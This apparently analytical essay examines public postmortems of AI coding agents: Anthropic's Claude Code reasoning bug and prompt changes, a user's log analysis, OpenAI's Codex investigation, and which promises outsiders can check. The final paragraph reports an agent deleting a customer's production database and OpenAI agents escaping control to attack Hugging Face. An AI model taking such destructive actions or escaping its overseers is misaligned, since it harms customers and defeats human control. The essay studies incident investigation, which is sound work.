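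Only the second was a bug in the code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so the model can see why it chose its previous actions. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because the provider's cache would have expired by then and a shorter input would be cheaper to process. Instead, the program cleared it at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. If the user sent a message while a tool was running, even the current turn's reasoning was lost.

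A team that stored a list of message hashes for each model call would have seen reasoning disappear from the list after the idle hour. The cached token counts would have changed too. Anthropic believes that the altered inputs kept missing the cache and that these misses explain a separate complaint about users reaching their usage limits too fast. Anthropic doesn't mention using either record to find the bug.

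The bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Confirming the cause took over a week.

Afterwards Anthropic had two models review the code changes that introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave the models changes it already knew were faulty, and it doesn't report a false alarm rate.

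The third change shows that a company may have to act on weak evidence. It was a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which revealed the 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation used, but a test would need about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%. Reverting at once was sensible even if the evidence was thin, because the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and deleting a line is easy.

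Two of the three causes were therefore product decisions, and test results had supported both. In its tests of the effort setting, Anthropic had measured slightly lower intelligence and much less delay, but it couldn't tell from those tests whether users cared more about intelligence or speed.

### What users could measure

Claude Code stores session transcripts on users' own computers, so outsiders could investigate too. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's data. LeadDev reports that it is attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD.

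Its most useful measurements don't require reasoning text. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Any team with `execute_tool` spans that identify the files could calculate the same measures.

The proposed cause is more doubtful. The analysis linked the decline to reasoning text disappearing from the transcripts in early March. bcherny, from the Claude Code team, replied that a new setting hid the reasoning without reducing it. The analysis's own estimates fit that reply, putting the median length of reasoning at about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after all of it was hidden.

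The same estimates show a much larger fall earlier, from 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month. bcherny pointed to a change on 9 February, after which the model set its own reasoning length. Anthropic's postmortem does not explain that decline, because it lists no causes from before 4 March.

The decline may also be partly due to changes in the user's work. In March the user went from running a few simultaneous sessions to more than five, across ten projects. The baseline is short because Claude had deleted most of the user's January logs. A script that caught the agent making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this figure deserves little weight because the user had written the script in response to those incidents.

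### From a complaint to a server

When users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI avoided part of the privacy problem by investigating conversations that users had chosen to share. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers use a reported conversation's identifiers to trace it through the company's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

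Reports come only from people who notice a problem and choose to report it, so the team also looked for patterns without using conversation text. It modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. The results gave some support to separate evaluations in which older hardware did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed that hardware.

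Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also compared the exact tokens sent to the model across several months of software versions and found two extra newline characters, which it concluded were harmless. It could not have ruled out this cause without the old tokens. The team found no single large cause. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of small faults and shifts in behaviour over time, including a loss of accuracy when Codex repeatedly summarized a long conversation.

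### Which promises can be checked

OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem and Anthropic's Claude Code postmortem name no owners for their action items, unlike the example of a good postmortem in Google's workbook. They also set almost no deadlines, so an outsider can verify only some of the companies' promises.

| Action | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: more sensitive evaluations, in more places | only whether users still find faults first |
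| OpenAI, 2025: let behaviour problems block a launch | very little, because a blocked launch is usually invisible |
| OpenAI, 2025: announce subtle updates and their known limitations | the release notes |
| Anthropic, 2026: evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt | nothing directly |
| Anthropic, 2026: fix the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 | the release notes and the program's behaviour |
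| OpenAI, 2026: stop rewarding goblins | how often later models mention them |

Software fixes are the easiest to follow up because Anthropic's *Changelog* lists Claude Code's releases by version and date. Changes to a company's internal process matter more for the next incident but are the hardest to follow up.

Less than six months after making the first promise, Anthropic began investigating new complaints, and its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. The 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 ones were in the product, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise. But whatever it had added didn't cover changes to Claude Code well enough. Both Anthropic and the Codex team also concluded that more of their staff should use the same version as their customers, which suggests that internal use is a poor test when employees run a different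 version.

### What the public record leaves out

Published postmortems mostly cover faults that customers had already complained about, because a company that catches a fault before release has little reason to publish a postmortem. They also leave out faults that nobody noticed. These cases therefore can't show that users usually find faults before companies do.

Companies also choose when to publish and what to include. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre, quoted by LeadDev, noted that the Claude Code postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change and only days after the last fix. Early statements can differ from later ones. The postmortem called medium effort the wrong tradeoff, though bcherny had earlier defended it as "a sweet spot" for most users. In 2025 Anthropic first said the Sonnet 4 fault affected "a small percentage" of requests, and later reported that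 it peaked at 16% in one hour. Both can be true, since the first description covers a month, but they leave very different impressions. Investigators should save the early notices, with their dates.

Service faults are also easier to diagnose than one agent's harmful choice. A bad server or prompt affects thousands of sessions, so engineers can compare groups, find what the bad sessions share and undo the change. The disk-space run happened once, and its causes included a note and a set of permissions that no other customer had. Still, a service fault can contribute to a harmful choice. For example, an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may forget why it decided to leave a volume alone. The model name on a `chat` span would probably look normal during such a fault, so anyone reviewing an agent's mistake should check the provider's incident record for that day, and check again some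 weeks later.

First-hand accounts of harmful actions are starting to appear. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) describes how an AI agent deleted the production database of a customer of the hosting company Railway. The account includes the agent's request, a `volumeDelete` call with an access token. Like the storage log for data-02, the request identifies the harmful action but doesn't explain why the agent took it. In August 2026, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed everything.
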